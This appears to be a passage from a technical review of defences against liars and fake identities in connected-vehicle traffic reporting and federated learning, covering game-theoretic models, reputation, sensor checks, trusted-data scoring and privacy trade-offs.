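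Fake identities also undermine rules that rely on independent witnesses. The path-based rules assume that no car can forge an identity, since one device could otherwise pose as several unrelated paths. In federated learning, fake participants can copy an honest one, as in the digits experiment, and shift the result without inventing any data.

A server could set the trimmed mean to tolerate lies from nearly half its participants, but this greatly weakens the rule's guarantee. It also makes the server discard far more reports, including those from the few cars that travel a quiet road, even when every participant is honest.

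*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* treats this uncertainty as a game in which the server and the liars each choose a strategy without knowing the other's. The classic optimal rule for combining yes-or-no reports requires knowing which sensors lie and how often they flip their reports. The game approach lets the server choose a rule without that knowledge, but it does not raise the limit of one half, and the server still cannot tell how many of its participants are real.

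## Discounting every report alike

Robust aggregation compares reports with one another, so it fails once liars send most of them. A car can also give every report less weight, or ignore reports that look extreme, whoever sent them. This doesn't require an honest majority, but it weakens true warnings along with false ones. Suppose a road normally takes 10 minutes and a report puts it at 20. A car that gives the report half weight estimates 15 minutes, which is off by five whether the report is true or false.

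### Ignoring reports of heavy traffic

Kraus and colleagues used game theory to study what happens if honest cars ignore reports of long travel times and liars adapt. One player represents all the liars and chooses the travel time they claim for a road. The other represents all honest connected cars and chooses the threshold at which they start ignoring reports. The claimed time and the threshold must both lie between the average travel time and the longest possible one.

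If the claim reaches the threshold, the lie fails: the liars score 0 and the honest cars score the threshold minus the average. If the claim is below the threshold, the lie succeeds: the liars score the claim minus the average, plus 1, and the honest cars score the claim minus the threshold, which is negative.

The table gives the scores for an average of 10 minutes and a maximum of 13, with the liars' score first.

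| | Threshold 10 | Threshold 11 | Threshold 12 | Threshold 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 10 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 1, −2 | 1, −3 |
| Claim 11 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Claim 12 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 3, −1 |
| Claim 13 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 |

If the threshold is 13, the liars do best by claiming 12. The honest cars then do best by lowering the threshold to 12, the liars respond with 11, and so on until both numbers reach 10. Neither side can then gain by changing its choice alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and Kraus and colleagues prove that it is the only one. At this equilibrium, honest cars ignore every report of average or heavier traffic, so they no longer learn about real jams from one another.

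The proof skips the cases in which only the threshold or only the claim is above average, but the theorem still holds. If only the threshold is above average, honest cars gain by lowering it to the average. If only the claim is, they gain by raising the threshold to match it. The theorem assumes that each side settles on a single number. In this example, it is also an equilibrium for the liars to claim 10 or 11 at random with equal probability while the honest cars keep their threshold at 10.

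The payoffs are more questionable than the proof. With a threshold of 13, honest cars lose one point from a claim of 12 but three from a claim of 10, although 10 is the average and should mislead nobody. The payoffs also include no penalty for missing a real jam.

Suppose honest cars also earned four points for every minute by which the threshold exceeded the average, because a higher threshold lets them hear about more real jams. Their best threshold would then be 13 whatever the liars claimed, and the liars would claim 12. Honest cars would keep listening and put up with some lies. Whether sharing breaks down therefore depends on how much true warnings are worth.

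Kraus and colleagues point out that the game also simplifies matters by giving both groups equal weight, although they expect liars to be much rarer than honest cars, and by leaving out how reports spread and go out of date. They consider the result relevant only to extreme cases.

Simulations give some support to ignoring warnings. The lying cars ignored all jam reports and sometimes drove into real jams as a result. But in additional simulations with several real jams, they were still less affected than if they had heeded the reports.

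### Putting one's own measurements first

Kraus and colleagues also tested a less drastic defence, in which each car keeps a short history for every road:

1. The car stores a fixed number of travel times for the road, with no more than one from any other car.
2. It gives priority to times it measured itself. Reports from others can't replace them, even if they are newer.
3. If it has measured the road itself, it uses its latest measurement.
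4. Otherwise, it averages the stored reports and uses the one closest to that average.

With three stored reports, the last step always selects the middle one. For example, reports of 2, 3 and 20 minutes average 8.3, and the report closest to that average is 3. One liar therefore can't push the selected value outside the range of the other two reports, but two liars can.

In the simulation where six liars shared a route with a partly blocked road, a history of three reports nearly eliminated the harm. Honest connected cars making the same trip took 10% longer on the first day and 3% longer on the sixth. Without the history, they took 27% longer on the first day and 102% longer on the sixth.

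In another test, 32 or 100 liars made false claims about the same 13 main roads. Without the defence, these lies had lengthened trips by only about 7%. A history of one report limited the increase in honest connected cars' journey times to 3% or 4%, and a history of three removed it. Kraus and colleagues compare these results with increases of 113% and 110% without the defence, but those came from liars who lied about their own routes, so the comparison greatly overstates the harm the defence prevented.

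A history of one report contains nothing to outweigh a false one, so its benefit probably came from the priority given to a car's own measurements. But under that priority, a car that found a road clear yesterday would ignore a true report of a jam there today. The simulated cars repeated the same trips every day, so they would soon have had their own measurements for their usual roads and made little use of other cars' reports. Kraus and colleagues don't report how the rule affects journey times when nobody lies.

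They also tried adding about 80 trusted cars, such as ambulances and police cars, whose reports counted as much as a car's own measurements. This made no significant difference once cars kept a history.

### Liars who form coalitions

Liars could respond by jointly filling a car's history with false reports. Kraus and colleagues model this as a second game, in which liars choose the size of their coalition and honest cars choose the length of their history. The side with the larger number wins, but larger numbers carry larger penalties. In equilibrium, both sides choose the maximum and score zero. With a maximum of three, each side would score two if both chose one, but either could then gain by switching to two.

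The game assumes that a coalition must be larger than the history to control it. But under the rule described above, a coalition needs only a majority of the stored reports. If two of three reports contain the same lie, they determine the figure the car uses.

In simulations by Kraus and colleagues, coalitions of liars achieved little. The simulations grouped 32 or 100 liars into pairs or fours that drove the same route at about the same time. The table shows how much longer trips took for honest connected cars with liars present than without them.

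| Stored reports per road | Coalition size | 32 liars | 100 liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No coalition | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| 3 | No coalition | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% | 1% |

These coalitions lied about the 13 main roads instead of their own routes, so newer reports tended to replace their lies, as they had when liars acted alone. The earlier test with six liars is better evidence, because they lied about a route they shared and there were enough of them to fill a history of three. Even so, honest cars on that route took at most 10% longer. Kraus and colleagues didn't test many such groups at once, or Sybil identities, which would let one liar get around the limit of one report per car.

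### Ignoring reports that contradict one's own belief

The deviation test accepts a report only if it is close enough to what the receiver already believes. *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars* (Mundinger and Le Boudec, 2018) studies this test for devices that forward one another's messages and share opinions about which devices are reliable. The same mathematics could apply to cars that estimate how often a road is clear.

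Suppose the road is clear a fraction θ of the time, and a car estimates this fraction as R. The car always counts its own observations, but it accepts another car's report only if the report differs from R by at most d. A liar always reports 0, meaning that the road is never clear, so the car accepts the lie only when R is at most d.

Let s be the share of the car's information that consists of lies, with the rest coming from its own observations, and let w be the weight of an accepted report relative to one of those observations. If the car rejects every lie, R settles around θ. If it accepts every lie, R settles around

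(1 − s)θ / (1 − s + ws)

This false belief can last only if it is no greater than d. Otherwise, the car starts rejecting the lies and its belief returns to the truth. Setting the expression equal to d gives the threshold

s = (θ − d) / (θ − d + wd)

For θ = 0.8, d = 0.4 and w = 1, the threshold is one half. If reports count twice as much as the car's own observations, the threshold falls to one third.

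Below the threshold, the lies have no lasting effect, even on a car that starts out believing the road is never clear. Mundinger and Le Boudec confirmed this in simulations of 100,000 observations, with s as high as 0.45. Above the threshold, both the true belief and the false one can last for a while. In simulations with s = 0.8, R moved back and forth between about 0.8 and 0.16, because chance runs of observations sometimes carried it across the limit.

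The test can't reject a lie that is close to what the car already believes. If the road is clear only 30% of the time and d is still 0.4, the car accepts reports that it is never clear. With the same limit, the car also accepts the opposite lie on the first road, since a report that the road is always clear differs from 0.8 by only 0.2. To reject both lies there, d would have to be below 0.2. A limit that strict could make the car reject honest reports of roadworks until it had seen them itself.

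The model has one honest participant and one liar, so every report the honest participant receives is a lie. The threshold share s is therefore not the share of liars among participants. Mundinger and Le Boudec suggest that reports from other honest participants would act somewhat like extra observations of one's own, but they leave this for later work.

They also assume that liars always make the most extreme claim. A subtler liar could report a value exactly d below whatever the car currently believes, so that every lie passes the test. With w = 1, R would then settle around

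θ − sd/(1 − s)

as long as the liar never has to report a value below zero. With s = 0.4, the car's belief would fall from 0.8 to about 0.53, although extreme lies would have had no lasting effect at that share. Mundinger and Le Boudec acknowledge that extreme lies are easier to filter out.

### A deviation test for shared models

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test, BALANCE, for learning without a server. Each participant trains its model, receives its neighbours' models and ignores any too far from its own. It then averages the rest and combines that average with its own model.

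In round t of T, the greatest distance allowed is

γ · e^(−κt/T) · (length of the participant's own model)

where γ sets the initial limit and κ controls how quickly it shrinks. The limit shrinks because honest models should become more alike during training. In the main experiments, it started at 30% of the length of the participant's own model and fell to about 11%. The participant gave its own model half the weight, so one round of averaging could shift it by at most 15% of its length at the start and about 5.5% at the end, even if every accepted model was false.

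Unlike the trimmed mean, the test doesn't require participants to estimate how many of their neighbours are lying. Fang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, liars don't slow training but can leave an error floor that rises with γ. The proof assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution and that honest participants would remain connected to one another if the liars were removed. Without the second assumption, liars could surround an honest participant and become its only source of other models.

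In the main tests, four of the 20 participants were liars, and each participant had ten neighbours. Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE outperformed existing methods. With the median method, the worst model among honest participants misread 14% of handwritten digits when nobody lied, but up to 66% under attack. The worst model is a useful measure because an average could hide a participant whose neighbours were mostly liars.

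The proof assumes that participants have similar data, but most of the tests gave them different mixes. A participant with very unusual data could still find every honest neighbour's model too far from its own and end up learning alone.

### When drivers stop trusting the service

Drivers can also discount everything a navigation service tells them after it has misled them. Ka and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation*, simulated this on the Sioux Falls road network. In their simulation, the platform rather than its participants supplies the false information, understating travel times on every route that uses at least one of ten central roads. At an intensity of 0.3, it shows a 20-minute route as taking 14 minutes.

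Trust is the ratio a/(a + b), where a is the evidence that guidance is accurate and b the evidence that it isn't. A day adds to a if the average error on the routes drivers take is under six minutes. If the error is over six minutes, the day adds to b, with five times the weight. Old evidence loses 5% of its weight each day. The less drivers trust the guidance, the more they rely on their own experience.

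The table gives the average increase in total travel time over the 50 days of false guidance, first with trust held constant and then with trust that responds to errors.

| Intensity | Fixed trust | Changing trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| 1.0 | 65.3% | 5.6% |

At 0.3, errors stayed within drivers' tolerance, so drivers kept following the guidance. The false guidance did more harm on average than at 0.7, where drivers soon stopped believing it. An attacker who wants to cause lasting delays would therefore do better to keep errors just within that tolerance.

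The average also hides the worst delays. At full intensity, travel time rose by as much as 54% before trust collapsed.

The first day's error was about 536 seconds multiplied by the intensity, so it would exceed six minutes at intensities above about 0.67. In the simulation, trust already made a clear difference at an intensity of 0.5. This may be because drivers crowded onto the routes that looked fast, which made the displayed times even less accurate.

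Ka and Ukkusuri found a similar pattern in the larger road network of Anaheim, California. At an intensity of 0.7, travel time rose by 14.5% with fixed trust and 2.2% with changing trust. At 0.3, the increases were 2.9% and 1.6%, but traffic in this network fluctuated by about 1.2% anyway, so the smaller difference is less reliable.

The harm also grows with the share of users who obey guidance. The model includes connected automated cars, which rely on guidance more than other drivers do. At an intensity of 0.7 with fixed trust, travel time rose by 29% with no such cars and by 66.5% when all cars were connected and automated. With changing trust, it rose by only 2.5% and 5.3%.

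Ka's doctoral thesis, *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Secure Connected and Autonomous Traffic Modeling*, also found that differences in how drivers respond reduce congestion under moderate attacks but help less under extreme ones. Following guidance too closely could itself make traffic worse.

### Lost trust after traffic recovers

When full-intensity false guidance ended, traffic returned to normal immediately, but drivers' trust took about 77 days to recover to 95% of its earlier level. Someone monitoring only travel times would have missed this slow recovery. During it, drivers also discounted honest guidance, so a true warning about a serious accident would have diverted fewer of them.

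Ka and Ukkusuri found a trade-off between limiting harm and recovering quickly. At an intensity of 0.7, when bad days counted no more than good ones, travel time rose by 7.8% during the attack and trust recovered in 38 days. When bad days counted 15 times as much, travel time rose by 1.2%, but recovery took 88 days.

The 77 days come from a model, not a measurement of real drivers. The researchers took some parameters from earlier studies and chose others for illustration, but calibrated none with field data. The result depends heavily on how fast drivers are assumed to forget. If they forget 5% a day, evidence loses half its weight in about two weeks. At 10% a day, recovery would take roughly half as long.

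Trust in the model also depends on whether the average error crosses a single limit, but real drivers probably react more gradually. At full intensity, the service shows a travel time of zero for the affected routes, which many people would presumably distrust at once.

Distrust may offer less protection against participants who report false jams. In the simulation, false guidance makes routes look faster than they are, so drivers take them and discover the error. A false jam instead keeps away the drivers who could disprove it, and under the model's rule, errors on roads nobody uses don't reduce trust.

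Research on drivers supports the idea that unreliable information loses influence. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Driver Reaction To Unreliable Traffic Information* (1995) warned that such information could lead drivers to discount or even ignore traffic messages. It noted that in some fields a single bad experience is enough to make people abandon a service, which would be a much faster loss of trust than in the simulation.

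In a driving-simulator study, *Driver Acceptance of Unreliable Traffic Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Settings*, participants received traffic information that was 100%, 71% or 43% accurate. They drove best and gave the highest ratings when the information was always accurate. Such experiments could help set the six-minute tolerance in Ka and Ukkusuri's model, but estimating how long trust takes to return would require following drivers for weeks.

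## Identifying liars and checking reports against trusted data

Information beyond the current reports can help a system tell a large group of liars from honest drivers who all see something unusual. It might come from the laws of motion, a record of each car's past reports, a roadside sensor or photos the operator has labelled itself. Collecting this information costs money or reduces privacy, and a system that uses it to identify liars will sometimes accuse honest participants.

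### Checking messages against the real world

van der Heijden and colleagues use the term misbehaviour detection for methods that judge a message by whether it matches the real world. Several simple checks are possible:

- **Range:** The position must be on a road and the speed must be possible.
- **Movement:** If a car reports 50 km/h but its position changes by 500 metres in ten seconds, it would have to be travelling at 180 km/h.
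- **Agreement:** Cars on the same road and in the same direction should report similar speeds. Direction matters because a jam may affect only one side of the road.
- **Own sensors:** A car's radar can measure the speed of the car ahead.

A liar can pass the range and movement checks by inventing a consistent journey. The agreement check works only when most nearby cars are honest, and radar covers only cars within view.

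Di Crescenzo, Ling and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Interactive Detection of Malicious Vehicular Network Data*, proposed a way to turn ordinary messages into votes:

1. A car receives messages that suggest a danger, such as an accident ahead, and alerts its driver.
2. For a short time, it collects the regular broadcasts of other cars. A car that drives past the supposed accident at normal speed counts as a vote against the alert.
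3. Votes from cars close to the spot count for more.
4. If enough votes go against the alert, the car stops trusting the sender's certificate.
5. When it next has a connection, it sends the messages to the certificate authority, which can revoke the certificate.

The vote comes after the alert, so it can't prevent the driver's first reaction. This delay matters most when cars follow one another closely under automatic control, because a false braking message could cause a collision within moments. The method also assumes that most nearby vehicles send correct data. If liars outnumber honest cars near the spot, they could vote down a true alert and cause an honest driver to lose their certificate.

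### Most of the accused may be honest

Suppose a city has 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which belong to liars. A detector that catches 95% of liars and wrongly flags 2% of honest vehicles would flag 95 liars and 198 honest vehicles, so about two thirds of the vehicles it flags would be honest.

| Share of liars | Liars flagged | Honest vehicles flagged | Liars among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | 200 | 5% |
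| 1% | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 84% |

Whether this is good enough depends on what the system does with the reports it flags. If it only ignores them, it loses 2% of the honest reports and cuts the share of liars from 1% to 0.05%. If it revokes the senders' certificates, it punishes two honest drivers for every liar.

Running the check repeatedly makes false accusations more common. A daily check with independent mistakes would flag 45% of honest vehicles at least once in 30 days. If two separate checks had to agree, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, they would flag 90 liars and only four honest vehicles. But mistakes are often not independent. A car with a badly adjusted GPS, for example, would probably fail both checks.

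### Reputation and how liars exploit it

A reputation system keeps a score for each vehicle, for example the share of its past reports that turned out to be true. It has to find out which reports were true, perhaps from later drivers on the same road.

A liar can build up a good score and then send false reports that the system will accept. Suppose a car's score is the share of its reports that were true, and the system accepts reports from cars that score at least 80%. After 100 true reports, a car can send 25 false ones and still score 80%. If each false report counts five times as much as a true one, it can send only five. But an honest car whose sensor is wrong once in 20 reports then scores 79%, and the system rejects its reports.

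Such a score also doesn't reflect how much each report matters. Kraus and colleagues simulated selfish drivers who lied only about their own routes. A car that lied about six roads and told the truth about 144 others would score 96%, even though those six lies are the ones that help its driver.

Reputation should work better against faulty devices than against liars, because a broken sensor's errors aren't timed for important moments. New identities are also a problem. If newcomers start with a low score, the system ignores honest ones, but if they start with an acceptable score, a liar can abandon an identity with a bad score and create a new one.

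### A rough sensor can break a tie

When five cars report 60 km/h and five report 10 km/h, a roadside sensor reading of 45 km/h can be used to decide which group to believe, even if the reading is inaccurate, because 45 is closer to 60 than to 10.

Shoukry, Mishra and colleagues used this idea against fake cars in *Sybil Attack Resilient Traffic Networks*. In their system, each car reports its own speed and the cars it detects nearby. If car A reports seeing car B, but B doesn't report A, at least one of the reports is false. A may not exist, or B may be hiding it, so the contradiction doesn't show who is lying.

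The system finds every group of cars whose reports fit together. It compares each group's average speed with an estimate from sensors in the road and picks the group with the smallest squared difference over a period of time. It then calculates the final speed from that group's reports, which should be more accurate than the sensors. The size of the group doesn't matter, so the system can choose a few honest cars over many fake ones.

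In a simulation of rush-hour traffic in Bologna, the unprotected system sent all the vehicles under study onto side roads when 80% of the reported cars were fake. Their average trip took almost an hour, compared with a few minutes when the system used the sensor check.

Liars can still succeed if the sensor is inaccurate. If the true speed is 60 km/h and the sensor reads 45, a false group can win by reporting any speed between 30 and 60. The liars can cause an error up to twice the sensor's own. Averaging over time reduces random sensor error, but not the error of a sensor that always reads low. The proof by Shoukry and colleagues assumes that sensor errors average out to zero.

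Finding all consistent groups also takes a lot of computation. With two yes-or-no questions about each car (is it real, and is it honest?), ten cars give more than a million combinations. A faster version with one question per car gives only 1,024 combinations, but it performed worse with 80% fake cars than with 30%.

A traffic model has to estimate conditions on roads without sensors, and its estimates become less accurate farther from the nearest sensor. New roadside equipment is expensive. Van der Heijden and colleagues cite an estimate of $3,000 to $5,000 to install and run one roadside radio unit, so equipping 2,000 roads with one each would cost $6 million to $10 million.

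### Scoring model updates against trusted data

In federated learning, the server can check participants' updates against a small set of correctly labelled examples. FLTrust (Cao et al., 2020) computes the server's own update from these examples and compares its direction with that of each participant's update. If the server's update is (1, 0), an update of (0.8, 0.6) gets a trust score of 0.8. An update of (−0.8, −0.6) gets no weight because it points away from the server's, and (0, 50) gets none because it is perpendicular. The server then rescales the accepted updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score. A liar therefore can't gain influence by sending a huge update or by recruiting other liars whose updates point the wrong way.

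Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, proposed testing the participants' models directly:

1. The server measures each model's error on the trusted data and ranks the models from best to worst.
2. It starts with the best one and averages in the next.
3. If the average has a smaller error than before, it keeps the addition and tries the next model. Otherwise it stops.

The result is at least as good on the trusted data as the best honest model, so one honest participant per round is enough. The server can fill that role itself by training a model on its own trusted data. A false model can rank first only if it is at least as accurate on the trusted data as every honest model, so it can do little harm to anything those data measure.

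The table shows average accuracy in tests with ten participants. The server told MultiKrum how many were lying, but FedGreed didn't need to know.

| Images | Lie | Liars | Participants' data | FedGreed | MultiKrum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Flipped labels | 8 | Somewhat different | 96.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Digits | Flipped labels | 8 | Very different | 67.9% | 5.4% | 18.4% |
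| Clothing | Random noise | 8 | Somewhat different | 83.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Clothing | Random noise | 3 | Very different | 19.4% | 79.8% | 17.2% |
| Clothing | Random noise | 5 | Very different | 11.7% | 71.9% | 14.0% |

FedGreed did well with a large majority of liars, but failed with only three liars when participants held very different data. A participant whose pictures are nearly all of shirts trains a model that misclassifies most other clothes, so this honest model can score as badly as random noise on the trusted data. MultiKrum did better in those tests because noisy updates are far from one another as well as from honest ones, so they don't cluster together. The limit of one half applies to liars who coordinate, and these liars didn't.

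*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) requires every participant to add the same few trusted examples, copied many times, to its own training data. The server then checks how confident each returned model is about them. A model is normally highly confident about examples it has just trained on, but many false updates sharply reduce that confidence. To learn how to tell honest updates from false ones, the server simulates honest and lying participants in advance.

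In a test where 27 of 30 participants lied, using seven kinds of lie, FedGuard reached 92.9% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.3% on traffic signs. Plain averaging without liars reached 97.3% and 99.2%.

FLTrust reached only 27.4% on the digits, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The trusted set was 0.01% of the data, or about seven images, so it couldn't include all ten digits. FLTrust needs trusted data to determine which direction is right, whereas FedGuard mainly needs them to check whether participants trained as instructed. The result suggests that FedGuard needs less trusted data, not that FLTrust fails when it has enough.

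In a smaller test, seven of eight participants lied for ten rounds, and FedGuard accepted none of their 70 updates. Another rule, which rejected the updates that did worst on trusted data, accepted only five of the 70, yet the model trained with it did no better than guessing. A few missed updates can therefore be enough to ruin a model. None of the seven lies was designed to get past FedGuard's check, so FedGuard may accept some updates from liars who know how it works.

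### When trusted data leave someone out

Suppose the server's trusted photos show city roads without ice. A liar's model that labels every icy road as dry can still get a perfect score. An honest model from a mountain driver, trained mostly on icy roads, may do worse on city streets and lose its influence, even though the system needs that driver's data most.

Adding a few photos of icy roads helps only a little, because they barely affect the overall score. The operator would have to score icy roads separately, using enough photos to get a reliable result.

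Kritharakis and colleagues used half of the standard test images as trusted data and measured final accuracy on the other half. The trusted data therefore closely resembled the final test data, so they didn't test what happens when the two differ.

Somebody also has to choose the trusted data, and Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025) warn in *FIDELIS* that a validation set may be unrepresentative or itself poisoned. Their system replaces the trusted server with the participants. Each one trains a "judge" model on public data, everyone votes for the best judge, and an update counts only if it gets more than half of the participants' votes. The system therefore doesn't rely on one trusted organisation, but it again requires most participants to be honest.

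### Making fake participants expensive

A reputation score or a vote offers little protection if one person can create thousands of participants. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives prices of about $0.30 for a fake Facebook or X account and $0.03 for a phone-verified Google account. At those prices, an attacker could match 1,000 honest participants for $30 to $300. If every participant needed a phone, this would cost $25,000 at the $25 per phone that Shejwalkar and colleagues gave. Requiring a certificate tied to an approved vehicle should raise the cost much further, unless the owner can use several pseudonyms at once.

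Some defences for social networks look for fake users by their connections, because fakes tend to connect mostly to one another. Shoukry and colleagues explain that this isn't reliable on roads, because a real car can lie and report fake cars around it. Honest cars truthfully report seeing the real car, so the fakes are connected to the honest cars through it.

Another approach is to verify that a device is physically present. Buildings and other objects reflect radio signals, which gives each transmitter's location a recognisable pattern. Several identities with the same pattern probably come from one device. The method works less well in open country, where there are few reflections.

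### Paying for good updates

Payments could give participants a reason to be truthful. In the mechanism by Commey and colleagues, the server tests each update on 200 private examples. If the loss is below 2.5, it pays the sender 10 units and includes the update in the average. Taking part costs 2 units. An update that passes with probability P therefore earns an average of

10P − 2

Honest updates nearly always pass and earn about 8. False updates that always fail lose 2, so someone who cares only about money would do better to be honest or not take part.

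When 50 of the 100 participants flipped labels, the model classified 96.7% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 81.6% for Krum and 43.5% for plain averaging. But the liars kept lying even though it was unprofitable, so the result shows that the server's test can filter out false updates, not that payments make people honest.

The proof also leaves out saboteurs who value the damage itself. If an accepted false update is worth B units to a saboteur, lying is more attractive than honesty when

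P(10 + B) > 10

That happens once B exceeds 10 if false updates have an even chance of passing, but it never happens, whatever the value of B, if they always fail. Stopping a determined saboteur therefore depends on the test, and the payment matters mainly to people who want money.

The threshold of 2.5 is also easy to meet. A model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%, whatever the image, has a loss of about 2.30, so it would earn the full payment without having learned anything. Someone with many fake identities could collect that payment many times.

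The reported payments are also hard to explain. With 50% liars, the reported total is about 31,200 units, but paying 50 honest participants 10 units in each of 40 rounds would cost only 20,000. Either the server also paid some liars, or the total measures something else.

### What privacy hides

Most of these methods depend on linking each report to its sender, and privacy protection hides that link. For instance, a vehicle loses its reputation when it changes its pseudonym. If a car changes its pseudonym every five minutes and other drivers can confirm two of its reports in that time, no pseudonym has more than two confirmed reports. An authority that can link the pseudonyms could keep a lasting score and revoke all of a liar's certificates together, but it could also track every honest driver.

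Encrypted sums cause a similar conflict in federated learning. Suppose three cars want to report 48, 52 and 51 km/h without revealing their own speeds. The first two agree on a secret number, 500, which the first adds and the second subtracts. The second and third do the same with 300. The server receives 548, −148 and −249, which add up to the correct total of 151. It can calculate the mean but not the median, and it can't check whether any one speed is plausible. FedGreed and FedGuard need to test each participant's model separately, which encrypted sums prevent. Some designs try to combine both kinds of protection. Jiang and colleagues cite RFLPA, a 2024 design that uses trusted data together with encrypted sums.

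Local differential privacy protects participants by adding random noise to their data before they send it. For instance, each car might report truthfully whether a road is icy with a probability of 75%, and report the opposite otherwise. On a dry road, a quarter of honest cars then report ice. If q is the share of all reports that say "ice", the server corrects for the noise by estimating the true share as

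(q − 0.25) / 0.5

Suppose 20 of 100 cars are liars who skip the random step and always report ice on a dry road. The random step leads 20 of the 80 honest cars to report ice too, so q is 0.4 and the server estimates that 30% of cars observed ice. Without privacy noise, the estimate would have been 20%. Correcting for the noise therefore increases the liars' effect on the estimate, and none of their reports looks suspicious because many honest cars also reported ice.

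Stronger privacy makes the problem worse. If honest cars report truthfully only 60% of the time, the corrected estimate rises to 60%, so a fifth of the cars can make the server classify the road as icy. If the liars instead randomize their false observation the way honest cars do, the average estimate stays at 20% at both privacy levels.

Hsu and colleagues found a similar pattern in four privacy methods for collecting people's journeys. They tested fake users who wanted certain routes to look popular, as a travel agency might. With 20% fake users, the attack more than quadrupled a score for how often the chosen stretches of route appeared in the data. False journeys that skipped the noise added by the privacy methods had a much larger effect than those that went through it, and simple defences didn't stop them.
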